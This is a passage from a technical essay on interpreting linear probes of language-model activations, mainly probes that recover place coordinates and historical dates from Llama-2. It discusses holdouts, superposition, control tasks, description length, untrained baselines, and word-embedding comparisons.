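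The researchers chose longitude labels that run from −180 to 180 degrees. The computer scientist Ernie Davis, whom Marcus quotes, complained that the map treats longitude as a line, with no sign that the two ends meet. When jacob_drori trained a probe on three-dimensional coordinates instead, it produced a globe.

### Why a failed holdout does not show absence

A probe can fail on information that the activations contain if that information is laid out along a curve. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the activations contain only a perfect circle of months. A probe trained on January to September to predict the month's number then predicts 6.6, 5.0 and 3.4 for October, November and December. A probe trained on the same months to predict the sine and cosine of the month's angle places all three withheld months exactly. It is therefore worth trying labels that match the shape a property might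 have before concluding that the property is missing.

Superposition is another possible cause. A network is in superposition when it represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the concepts' directions have to overlap. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a concept can then be linearly represented without being linearly accessible. Each concept adds its own direction to the activation in proportion to its strength, but no single weighted sum of the activation's components recovers that strength for every combination of concepts.

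Their example has three concepts, A, B and C, packed into two dimensions, with at most two active at a time. The probe must detect whether the strength of A, which runs from 0 to 1, is above 0.5. Its training data pairs A with B and B with C, but never A with C. To see what can go wrong, suppose that the three directions are 120 degrees apart, so that they sum to zero:

$$d_A+d_B+d_C=0$$

A probe with weights $w$ that measures A correctly and ignores B has $w\cdot d_A=1$ and $w\cdot d_B=0$. By the sum above, $w\cdot d_C=-1$, so the probe's output is the strength of A minus the strength of C. This causes no errors in training, where A and C never occur together. On the withheld pair, with A at 0.8 and C at 0.6, the output is 0.2 and the probe misses A. If all strengths are equally likely, it misses three quarters of the cases in which A is above 0.5.

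The activation still determines the strength of A. When at most two concepts are active, the activation lies between their directions, so a nonlinear method can identify the concepts and solve for their strengths. In simulations with up to 500 concepts, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that a linear probe scored about 0.83 on new combinations, while a nonlinear method given the true directions scored about 0.97.

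They also estimate how many dimensions each kind of recovery needs. With $n$ concepts, of which $k$ are active at once, the requirements grow as

$$k\log\frac{n}{k}\quad\text{(nonlinear)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{n}{k}\quad\text{(linear)}$$

For a million concepts with 100 active, this gives about 920 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and 20,000 for linear recovery. Llama-2-7B has 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for nonlinear recovery but far too few for linear recovery. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because both formulas contain unknown constants, which are set to 1 here. Nobody knows how many concepts a language model holds.

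Withholding a country, such as France, creates this kind of new combination. The probe has learned to cancel interference from the tags of its training countries, but not from the tag for France. If that tag overlaps with the probe's latitude direction, it shifts the predicted latitude of every French place by about the same amount. R² could then be very low even though the predicted order of places within France is right. Such interference could also explain the constant shift that Gurnee and Tegmark suspected in their predictions for withheld books and films.

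Barin-Pacela and colleagues did not test this failure on natural text, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts. Superposition could therefore explain a failed country holdout, but no one has shown that it does. One can always explain an unusually low score by positing some arrangement that a linear probe cannot read. Such an explanation deserves more weight if it also predicts something checkable, such as correct order inside the withheld group or success with a nonlinear probe on the same holdout.

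### Whether the model uses the property

Even a perfect score on every withheld group would not show that the model uses the property. Gurnee and Tegmark's best evidence of use comes from a time neuron in Llama-2-7B. Changing its activity changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. They gave the model each work's title and creator, followed by "was written in 19", so that the next token would supply the decade. They then set the neuron's activity to the same value at every token, repeated this for a range of values, and tracked the probabilities of the five most likely next tokens. For comparison, they did the same with nine other neurons in the same layer.

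Three works are a small sample, and the prompt restricts the answer to the twentieth century. The neuron may also do more than encode dates. When Gurnee and Tegmark set its activity to zero on Wikipedia text, two of the ten predictions that worsened most were digits of a year, and seven were parts of titles of songs, albums or cartoons. Their text included many articles on contemporary entertainment, so titles had more chances to appear on the list. Even so, the neuron could be helping the model recall facts about recent popular culture, including dates.

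One of the space neurons is similarly ambiguous. The ten predictions that worsened most without it all concerned climate, mainly the codes for tropical climate types. This could be because the neuron tracks latitude or because it responds to descriptions of the tropics.

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) intervened on whole activations instead of single neurons. They trained probes to predict cities' coordinates from the activations of two small models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They then adjusted each city's activation to move the probe's prediction closer to the true location or further from it. The models became better at naming the city's country when the prediction moved closer, and worse when it moved away.

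*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that the improvement was much weaker than the damage. Damage is also easier to cause, since many changes to an activation would disrupt recall. The models had to name a country, so the experiment cannot distinguish coordinates from country tags. If the probe's map were built from tags, pushing along the probe's directions would strengthen or weaken those tags, which would also change the country the model names.

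Chen and colleagues also compared distances between countries in the activations with distances on the Earth, which requires no training on coordinates. If the activations represented countries only as unrelated tags, the rank correlation between the two sets of distances would be near zero. It averaged about 0.2, a result they describe as not highly robust. This is weak evidence of a geographic layout, though neighbouring countries may also be close in the activations because their city names look alike.

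A more demanding test would require the model to combine positions. Davis proposed asking the model for the distance between a city that the probe misplaces and one that it places correctly, then checking whether the answer matches the misplaced position. He strongly expects that it would not. Since the misplacement may be the probe's error, a better test would shift a city's activation along the probe's directions and check whether the model's answers about distances, compass directions and neighbours all change consistently.

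Researchers have come closer to this with positions described in a prompt. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), they pushed activations along directions such as "left" and "above" and then asked the model where an object was. The answers tended to follow the push, which they took as evidence that the model uses these directions. But pushing towards "left" could simply make the word "left" more likely.

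*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) found that linear probes for spatial variables in reasoning tasks reached R² values of at most 0.40. But replacing activations in the middle layers with those from a different spatial situation reliably shifted the answers towards that situation. So a model can depend on information that a linear probe recovers poorly.

For each pattern of held-out results, the table lists the remaining explanations and a test that could narrow them down. None of these patterns is enough to determine whether the model uses the property.

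| Held-out result | Explanations that remain | A useful next test |
|---|---|---|
| No better than a membership-only probe | Unrelated tags; a layout that is too faint or too curved for the probe; interference from superposition | Tune the penalty on whole groups, change the labels, or try a nonlinear probe |
| Right direction, but too close to the middle | Shared regional tags; a mesh; a bent layout | Withhold the neighbours as well |
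| Success on single countries, failure on continents | Regional tags; a mesh; a strongly curved layout | Increase the block size in steps |
| Off-centre middle periods accurate, end periods pulled back | A curved timeline; overlapping period tags | Use fewer principal components |
| Right order inside a withheld group, wrong position | A layout with a shifted offset; cues such as climate that cross group borders | Compare places with similar climates, or control for other such cues |
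| Accurate positions even for distant blocks | A shared layout, whether or not it comes from word statistics | Change the activations and ask questions that combine positions |

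## Checking what the probe can learn by itself

A block holdout keeps one group's labels from the probe, but the probe can still learn a lot from the other groups. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations preserve their input completely, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

If every name produces a different activation, a flexible probe can learn to map each activation to the label its name had in training. The probe's weights then act as a lookup table, which works however the activations are arranged.

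The same point holds in terms of information. A network computes its activation $h$ from the text $x$, so $h$ cannot carry more information about a property $z$ than the text does:

$$I(z;h)\le I(z;x)$$

The two are equal if $h$ determines the text. Belinkov reports an argument by Pimentel and colleagues that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of $I(z;h)$. That is reasonable for measuring information, but a layer that merely copied the text would get the highest possible score. To learn how the activations are arranged, a tester must restrict the probe or measure how much the probe can do without any such arrangement.

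### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang used a control task to measure a probe's capacity to memorise. Their real task was part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. For the control task, they assigned a random tag to each distinct word in the vocabulary. If "dog" was assigned "adverb", every occurrence of "dog" counted as an adverb, whatever the sentence. They trained the same kind of probe once on the real tags and once on the random ones. The difference in accuracy is the probe's selectivity.

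A probe can solve the random task only by identifying each word and memorizing its tag. Its best possible accuracy is therefore the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus any correct guesses on the rest.

The activations came from the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. Accuracies are percentages.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
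| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. The small gain on real tags may therefore come from the probe's extra capacity rather than from more information in ELMo. The last two rows show that most of this capacity is unnecessary. When Hewitt and Liang made each probe compress the activation into ten numbers before choosing a tag, it lost almost no accuracy on the real task and became much worse at memorising. Dropout, a popular way to restrain a probe by randomly switching off some of its inputs during training, did not reliably help.

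The larger probe also often labelled a word like "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, when the correct tag was singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined a sign that the word was plural with a sign that it was part of a name. If so, the probe was building the category from simpler cues, much as a latitude probe can build a map from country tags.

Selectivity does not show how much a probe memorised on the real task. The linear probe reached 71.2% on the control task, where it could only succeed by memorising. It could have relied on memorising much less to reach 97.2% on the real tags.

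### The control score also depends on the activations

*Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) shows that accuracy on the control task depends on the model as well as the probe, even though the tags are random. The paper compares two ordinary probes with a prompting method on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. For the prompting method, the researchers kept GPT-2's weights fixed and trained a prefix of 200 artificial token vectors so that the model itself would output the right tag. They then repeated all the experiments on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights.

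| Method | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained, random tags | Selectivity | Untrained GPT-2, real tags | Untrained, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |
| Larger probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |

Prompting is the worst of the three methods by selectivity but the best when tested on the untrained network, where it scores barely more than the 12.58% that comes from always guessing the most common tag. The control score depends on the network as well as the method. It falls from 74.48 on the trained network to 7.66 on the untrained one for prompting, and from 69.58 to 45.71 for the larger probe.

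The untrained network is also an imperfect control. Li and colleagues suggest that random weights may prevent a prefix from steering the model, which would make prompting appear to learn less by itself than it does.

Hewitt and Liang's results show the same dependence. The linear probe's accuracy on random tags was 71.2% on ELMo's first layer, 65.2% on its second, and 75.7% on a version with untrained upper layers. The untrained version was the easiest to memorise from, the opposite of the GPT-2 result, probably because it kept ELMo's word vectors, whereas Li and colleagues reset every weight. Selectivity is therefore most useful for choosing between probes on the same activations, since part of any difference between layers or models comes from how easily a probe can tell words apart.

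### What random labels miss

Control tasks detect memorising, but a probe that relies on country tags does not need to memorise individual names. It uses the fact that places in France have similar latitudes, and random labels destroy that pattern along with all the others.

A control task of this kind would be almost useless in the world dataset. Each name appears once, so no probe could predict the random coordinates of a new name, and selectivity would roughly equal the ordinary score. Repeating the names would not help much, because an unpenalised linear probe with 4,096 weights fits on average only about 10% (4,096/39,585) of the variance in random labels. A probe that used only each place's country could score 0.96 on the real latitudes, so its selectivity would still be a high 0.86.

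A control suited to this shortcut assigns random labels to countries instead of names. For example, the tester could give every country the latitude of some other country, chosen at random, and train a new probe on a random split. The earlier shuffle of the invented world's latitudes, from 10, 20, 50 and 60 degrees to 50, 10, 60 and 20, was a control of this kind. The last row of the table adds activations that hold both kinds of feature:

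| What the activations hold | R², true latitudes | R², shuffled latitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Membership features | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Linear coordinate | 0.99 | 0 |
| Membership features and linear coordinate | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A large gap between the two scores is good evidence that the probe needed the true geography. Equal scores are harder to interpret. They show that the probe could have reached its score without a map, but they don't rule out a map, since the last row contains a perfect one. Equal or nearly equal scores are likely for Llama-2, because it seems to have features for individual states, and presumably for countries too.

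The tester can also prevent memorising by withholding words from training. In 2015, Levy and colleagues questioned whether classifiers trained on word vectors learn to recognise that one thing is a kind of another, as a cat is a kind of animal. A word like "animal" is the correct category in many training pairs, so a classifier can learn to accept it whatever the other word is. Levy and colleagues called this lexical memorisation. It doesn't help on the test if the training and test pairs have no words in common.

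A control task measures how much a probe could memorise, and withholding words from training means that memorising can't help the probe label them. But a withheld adverb such as "quickly" still ends in "-ly", like many adverbs in the training set, so the probe could label it by its ending. Withholding French places has the same limitation if they share a tag with the rest of western Europe.

### Description length

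Two probes can be equally accurate even though one learned its task from a few examples and the other needed thousands. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) propose a score that also accounts for how many examples a probe needs. They treat probing as communication between a sender who has the activations and the labels and a receiver who has only the activations. The score is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels.

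If a probe gives the correct label a probability of $p$, sending that label costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. The receiver needs the same probe to decode the message, and in their online code neither side has to transmit its weights. The sender starts with a small portion of the labels, at a cost of $\log_2 K$ bits each if there are $K$ possible labels. Both sides then train identical probes on those labels and use them to encode the next portion. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the data run out. If the portions end at items $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S$, the total is

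$$L = t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}}\log_2 p_i(y_j\mid x_j)$$

where $p_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels.

Suppose there are 800 labels of four kinds. One set of labels follows a clear pattern in the activations, and the other is so irregular that the probe has to learn it piece by piece. For simplicity, the probe gives every correct label in a portion the same probability.

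| Labels sent | Clear pattern: probability | Clear pattern: bits | Irregular: probability | Irregular: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0.25 | 200 | 0.25 | 200 |
| 101–200 | 0.8 | 32 | 0.4 | 132 |
| 201–400 | 0.9 | 30 | 0.6 | 147 |
| 401–800 | 0.9 | 61 | 0.9 | 61 |
| Total | | 323 | | 540 |

By the last portion the two probes are equally good, so testing only the finished probes would show no difference. The irregular labels still take two thirds more bits because their probe learned more slowly.

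Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tasks with a large probe. On ELMo's context-independent word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to encode and the real ones took 173. They tried ten probe designs on these vectors. Eight were more accurate on the random tags, but the code for the real tags was shorter with all ten.

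They tried a second method that transmits the probe explicitly and prunes it in the process. On ELMo's first layer, the pruned probe kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers for the real tags, but 272 and 260 for the random ones. A probe that needs few units also needs few examples, so the two methods largely agree.

Description length depends on the type of probe, as Belinkov notes, and it does not rule out country tags, because a probe that reads them can encode most places in few bits after seeing one or two from each country. But it can help interpret the ambiguous row in the table of shuffled latitudes. With membership features and a coordinate, the finished probe scores 0.99 on both true and shuffled latitudes. Before the probe has seen the country at latitude 60, though, it predicts 56.6 for that country when the latitudes are true, and the coordinate does not help nearly as much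 when they are shuffled. The true latitudes should therefore have the shorter code.

Sending the data one country at a time would make this difference as large as possible, because every portion would then be a block holdout. For latitudes, the probe would have to predict a probability distribution instead of a single number.

### Probes on a few principal components

A tester can also reduce a probe's capacity instead of measuring it. Gurnee and Tegmark worried that a probe with 4,096 to 8,192 weights per coordinate could memorise a lot. Their probes on the largest principal components, described earlier, had a hundred to a thousand times fewer weights.

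*Language Models Represent Space and Time* interprets the gap between rank correlation and R² as a sign that Llama-2 has its own coordinates, although, as explained earlier, some gap would appear either way. It also argues that features for space and time must explain a good deal of variance to appear in the top dozen principal components. The first few components mostly separated types of entity, such as cities from landmarks, and the paper suggests this is why the probe needs more than a few.

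The absolute score of a small probe may be more informative than the gap. A probe with $k$ components and an intercept can place at most $k+1$ countries freely, and their positions determine all the others. If there were 273 equal-sized countries with unrelated tags of equal strength, 12 components would capture only about 12/272, or 4%, of the variance between countries, so tags like these could not produce a good world map from 12 components.

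A small probe's success could still come from coarser tags. By the estimate given earlier, about 74% of the variance in latitude and 91% of the variance in longitude lies between continents, and four components that only separated five continents could capture all of it. Tags for countries with many places also vary more across the dataset, so they tend to appear in the leading components, where a small probe can use them. A small probe therefore still needs a block holdout. It can also fail when the property is present but faint and lies outside the leading components.

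Belinkov describes another proposal by Pimentel and colleagues, to report accuracy over a range of probe complexities instead of choosing one size, and to look for probes that are both simple and accurate.

### Untrained networks

An untrained network has the same architecture as the model under test, but random weights. It has learned nothing, so a probe's success on it must come from the input, the architecture and the probe itself. Researchers have found that probes do surprisingly well on such networks. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, the linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on a version of ELMo with untrained upper layers, compared with 97.2% on the trained first layer.

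Description length separates trained from untrained layers more clearly than accuracy does. For labels describing the grammatical relation between two words, Voita and Titov's probe scored 94.0% on trained ELMo and 90.3% on ELMo with untrained upper layers. Encoding the labels took 74 kilobits with the trained model and 106 with the untrained layers. On the word vectors alone, accuracy was 80.9%, so even random mixing of words with their neighbours made the task much easier.

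Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, explain why a linear probe can succeed on random features. Each random feature is some arbitrary curve or wave over the inputs. A probe can add up many of these with suitable weights to approximate almost any smooth function, in the way that a sum of waves can approximate a straight line. For $k$ properties, a sufficient number of features is

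$$d=\frac{k\,K^2R^2}{\epsilon\,\delta}$$

where $K$ bounds the size of each feature, $R$ measures how hard the properties are to build from such features, $\epsilon$ is the acceptable squared error and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of an unlucky draw. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that, with enough features, linear decodability shows nothing about what a network has learned. Whether real networks are that wide is a separate question, which they tested by experiment.

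### Looking at the activations from the other direction

Kutluozen and colleagues propose three further tests. **Reverse predictivity** swaps the roles of property and activation. Instead of predicting latitude from the activation, a linear model predicts the activation from latitude. The score is the share of the activations' variance that the property accounts for:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}}=\frac{\text{variance linear in the property}}{\text{total variance of the activations}}$$

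Suppose two entries of an activation hold two properties exactly, each with a variance of 1, and 1,000 other entries vary for unrelated reasons with a variance of 0.01 each. An ordinary probe can recover both properties perfectly, but reverse R² is $2/(2+10)\approx 0.17$. Two properties cannot explain more variance than the two largest principal components, so Kutluozen and colleagues also divide the score by the share of variance those components explain.

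**Spectral concentration** measures how closely the property aligns with the leading components. For two properties, the tester takes the two largest components, rescales them to equal variance, and averages the share of each component's variance that a linear function of the properties explains.

In a **transfer** test, the tester trains a probe under one condition and scores it under another. Transfer is a form of block holdout and is related to tests neuroscientists use on brain recordings.

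Kutluozen and colleagues checked the tests in a simulation with two known properties. They turned the properties into 256 fixed random waves and passed these to a small network. They either left the network untrained or trained it to report the properties. Once the untrained network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered the properties almost perfectly. At 1,024 units, the untrained network's reverse R² was still about 0.2. A trained network reached 0.78, or 0.99 if training also penalised large weights. An ordinary probe scored 1.000 on both trained networks.

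The other measures separated trained from untrained networks less well at this width. The untrained network's spectral concentration rose from 0.16 at 4 units to 0.71 at 1,024. Its two largest components held only about 25% of its variance, which limits reverse R² to about 0.25, so a score of 0.2 is roughly 80% of the maximum. Dividing reverse R² by this maximum narrows the gap between trained and untrained networks considerably. At large widths, the untrained network's transfer score, from points near the centre of the range to points further out, also came close to the trained networks' scores.

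### Results for vision models

Kutluozen and colleagues then tested real vision models. They generated 10,000 drawings in each of two styles, with four people and two animals in every drawing, and probed the models for the 12 numbers that gave their positions. In each cell of the table, the first value is for the trained network and the second is for an untrained copy. The last column gives the correlation between predicted and true positions when the probe was trained only on the other style.

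| Model | R² of ordinary probe | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration | Correlation in new style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B/16 | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.188 / 0.023 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.186 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.23 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP-B/16 | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.174 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |
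| ResNet-50 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.325 / 0.220 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.40 / 0.35 | 0.27 / 0.46 |

The trained DINOv3 and DeiT networks do better than their untrained copies in every column. The positions account for far more of the variance in the trained networks, but still less than a fifth. Kutluozen and colleagues place such models between a random feature map and one organised around the properties. Training moves a network towards the second extreme only if something in the training rewards it. The largest DINOv3 model had the highest ordinary R² in its family and the lowest reverse R², perhaps because it represents more things besides position.

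The other two models are less tidy. Untrained CLIP transferred to the new style almost as well as trained CLIP, and untrained ResNet-50 did better than its trained version. (Kutluozen and colleagues leave ResNet-50 out of their counts because its untrained copy kept default settings that training would normally adjust.)

Simple images can reverse the comparison. On 3D Shapes, a benchmark of single objects against plain backgrounds, trained and untrained DINOv3 both gave an ordinary R² of 0.96, but reverse R² was 0.11 for the trained network and 0.67 for the untrained one. Raw pixels scored 0.84. Position, size and colour account for most of what changes in such pictures, so a network that stays close to its input gets a high score without having learned anything. Changing how the tester encoded the properties also changed which network scored higher in two of the six comparisons on benchmarks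 like this one.

With a fixed ridge penalty, untrained DINOv3 had an ordinary R² of 0.33. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation raised this to 0.66, because untrained features vary much less than trained ones and a fixed penalty shrinks their contribution more. A tester who does not tune the penalty separately for the untrained network will exaggerate the effect of training.

The choice of score mattered just as much for transfer between styles. The trained DINOv3 probe's predictions in a new style correlated with the true positions at 0.38 in one direction and 0.53 in the other, but its R² was as low as −58.8. The two styles produced features on different scales, so the predictions were in a sensible order but far too large or too small. After Kutluozen and colleagues rescaled them using half of the new style's images, R² rose to 0.16 and 0.31, compared with 0.01 and 0.02 for untrained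 networks.

### Applying the reverse tests to maps

Kutluozen and colleagues tested no language models, but they suggest Gurnee and Tegmark's probes as a candidate. Country tags could mislead such a test. With 273 equal-sized countries and unrelated tags of equal strength, latitude and longitude would predict about 2/272, or 0.7%, of the activations' variance. But any two principal components of such tags also hold 2/272 of the variance, so the tags would reach the full ceiling. Measuring spectral concentration would reveal the tags, because the two leading components would not be specially connected to latitude or longitude.

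Low scores would not prove that Llama-2 has only tags. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their linear measures also give low scores to a property that lies along a curve, or to one that is faint because of superposition or low variance. A curved map among thousands of other features would have both problems.

A more direct version would combine the reverse test with a block holdout. The tester would fit a linear model that predicts activations from coordinates, leaving out France, and then use France's coordinates to predict the average activation of French places. If countries had unrelated tags, the prediction would be no closer to the actual French average than the average activation of the other countries is. A shared layout should make the prediction closer, but so would tags that overlap between neighbours, so the tester would also need to withhold France's neighbours.

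## Comparing a probe with word vectors and group labels

Control tasks and untrained networks show how much a probe can learn by itself, but not how much of its score comes from simple cues in ordinary text, such as the words that tend to appear near a place's name. To measure that, a tester can run the same probe on static word embeddings of the same names, which reflect only which words tend to appear together. If the probe scores nearly as well on these embeddings as on Llama-2's activations, its score on the activations is weak evidence that Llama-2 represents anything beyond word associations.

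### Maps from word statistics

Researchers recovered rough maps from text long before large language models existed. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) counted which words appeared in which paragraphs in samples from three newspapers. They compressed the counts to 300 numbers per word and used these to measure the similarity between each pair of 50 of the largest cities in the United States. A scaling algorithm then placed the cities on a plane, with similar cities close together. For the *Wall Street Journal*, the positions correlated with true longitude at 0.61 and with true latitude at 0.32. The other two newspapers gave correlations between 0.29 and 0.44. Students in Memphis who marked the same cities on a blank sheet did better, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.83.

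The newspaper maps are poor, but the algorithm was given no coordinates, so any geographic information in them must come from the text. Without coordinates, the algorithm also could not distinguish north from south, because a mirror image of the map fits the similarities equally well. Louwerse and Zwaan also worried that newspaper stories often open with a city and its state, which could make Memphis and Nashville look similar just because both are in Tennessee. So they counted how often two city names appeared within a few words of each other in a trillion-word web corpus. The correlations were 0.36 for longitude and 0.32 for latitude.

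*Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations* (Gatti, Marelli and colleagues, 2022) orients such a map without training on coordinates. It scores a city's latitude as the similarity of its word vector to "North" minus its similarity to "South", and uses "East" and "West" in the same way for longitude. For 25 European capitals in eight languages, true latitude accounted for 24% of the variance in the latitude scores, and true longitude accounted for 10% of the variance in the longitude scores.

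Supervised probes do better because they can pick out the useful directions. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) trained probes to locate 3,527 cities from Word2Vec vectors and from five small language models. They compared each probe's average error with that of a probe trained on shuffled coordinates. Linear probes reduced the error by 50% for Word2Vec, 56% for BERT-large, and 36% to 47% for the other four models. With nonlinear probes, Word2Vec gave the largest reduction. The average errors ranged from 2,500 to 5,000 km, and the researchers concluded that the models held only limited geographic information.

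Gurnee and Tegmark replied that the earlier studies of word statistics covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. That criticism is fair for Louwerse and Zwaan's study, but Liétard and colleagues used several thousand cities. Gurnee and Tegmark objected that the largest model in that study had only 345 million parameters, while the largest Llama-2 has about 200 times as many.

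The results strongly support the objection about size. On the world places dataset, Godey and colleagues found an R² of 0.34 for a Pythia model with 14 million parameters, 0.55 at 160 million, 0.68 at 1 billion and 0.75 at 2.8 billion. In the next comparison, static embeddings reach 0.50 to 0.59 on nearly the same places, about the level of the 160-million-parameter model. This suggests that small models will do no better than Word2Vec and that larger ones will do better. BERT-large was as accurate as the billion-parameter Pythia in Godey and colleagues' tests, which is consistent with the linear comparison of 2021, where it was the only model to beat Word2Vec.

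But an advantage for larger models does not show what they add beyond what word vectors already capture. In a newsletter post on Gurnee and Tegmark's results, *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?* (2023), Sebastian Ruder called it unsurprising that Llama-2 encodes places in a map-like way, because word vectors were already known to support analogies such as Paris − France + Italy ≈ Rome. He recommended using older models as baselines, which Gurnee and Tegmark had not done on their own data.

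### The same probe on the same names

Barenholtz ran that comparison on world places and historical figures, and made similar ones for published emotion and pain directions. He kept the original split, ridge probe and scoring, and changed only the input. For each name, he averaged the vectors of its words, ignoring word order. He left out names with no word in the embedding's vocabulary, which removed 8–15% of places and 2–3% of figures.

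These averages gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for death years, depending on the embedding. fastText scored highest of the three. The published R² scores for Llama-2-7B are 0.881 and 0.785, so word vectors reach roughly two thirds of the model's scores without any network processing the name.

The averages may understate what word vectors can do. About a quarter of the place names had the form "Iowa's Dallas County", and Barenholtz's procedure treats "Iowa's" as a single word. If an embedding has no vector for that word, the average loses the most informative part of the name.

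To see how word vectors could encode longitude, he looked for words whose similarity to a place name rises or falls with the place's position. Names of places further east are more similar to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", and names of places further west are more similar to American universities and cities such as "Purdue" and "Anaheim". "Mozambican" and "dengue" are more similar to the names of southern places. Similarity to a single word can correlate with a coordinate at up to 0.45. The signal is also spread widely. Deleting the directions that country names span, about 20 of GloVe's 300 dimensions, lowered the R² for latitude by only 0.095, from 0.47, though this was three times the drop from deleting the directions that comparable random words span.

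An average of word vectors cannot show which entity a name refers to. "Fully", for example, is a town in Switzerland, but its word vector mostly reflects the adverb. Barenholtz therefore also used the Wikipedia entity vectors from his continent holdout. These vectors come from Wikipedia2Vec, which also has ordinary word vectors. The table compares all the representations on the 5,984 test places and 4,707 test figures that have an entity vector.

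| Representation | Places: R² (latitude / longitude) | Places: median error | Death year: R² | Death year: median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| fastText, averaged words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 km | 0.62 | 160 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
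| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The two Wikipedia2Vec rows come from the same corpus and training, so the difference between them mostly reflects the value of knowing the right entity. For places, moving from averaged word vectors to entity vectors closes about 60% of the gap in R² to Llama-2-7B. For death years, it closes nearly 90%, and the remaining difference is within sampling error.

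Median errors show a much smaller gain for places. Entity vectors close only a fifth of the gap in median error, with half their predictions falling within 2,448 km of the truth, compared with 758 km for Llama-2-7B. Barenholtz describes the entity vectors as matching Pythia on coordinates. Their R² is about the same, but Pythia's median error is half as large, which makes it considerably more accurate for a typical place. Pythia must therefore place most names fairly well and a minority very badly, perhaps because it mistakes them for other places. Entity vectors never confuse two places with the same name, but they locate nearly everything imprecisely.

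A probe on a transformer also has far more inputs than one on a 300-dimensional word vector, and extra inputs alone can raise a score. Godey and colleagues checked this by joining each activation to a copy of itself, which did not raise the score, but this is a weak test because copies add no new directions. Barenholtz instead reduced the activations to their 300 largest principal components. Llama-2-7B's R² for places fell only from 0.88 to between 0.86 and 0.87, so the number of inputs explains little of the model's advantage over word vectors.

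Most of the probe's advantage over word embeddings comes from the layers of the network. Before the first layer, a transformer also has a fixed vector for each token. In Llama-2-7B, a probe on the average of these vectors over a name has an R² of 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, about the same as a probe on word embeddings. The layers raise both scores to 0.88.

### Order within countries

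A probe could score better by identifying more places' countries correctly or by locating places more precisely within their countries. Within-group correlation distinguishes the two, because a probe that used only country labels would score 0 on it. The next table gives Barenholtz's results for the 6,690 test places that GloVe covers. The last column shows the correlation to expect if a probe's errors were as large within countries as between them, calculated with the formula given earlier.

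| Representation | Within continents (latitude / longitude) | Within countries | Expected within countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.33 / 0.14 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.19 / 0.18 |
| Word2Vec | 0.39 / 0.18 | 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.64 / 0.33 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.34 / 0.32 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.80 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.48 / 0.42 |
| True country's average position | 0.92 / 0.82 | 0 | |

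Within continents, the correlations mainly measure whether a representation identifies the country, since a predictor given only the country beats every model. Within countries, GloVe and Word2Vec hardly order places, and Llama-2-7B orders them weakly.

Barenholtz concludes that the transformers' advantage comes mostly from sorting places into the right countries, and that their gain within countries is modest. This is correct as an account of R². He replaced each of Llama-2-7B's predictions with its average prediction for the place's true country. This erased all order within countries, but R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude because the averaging removed much more error than information.

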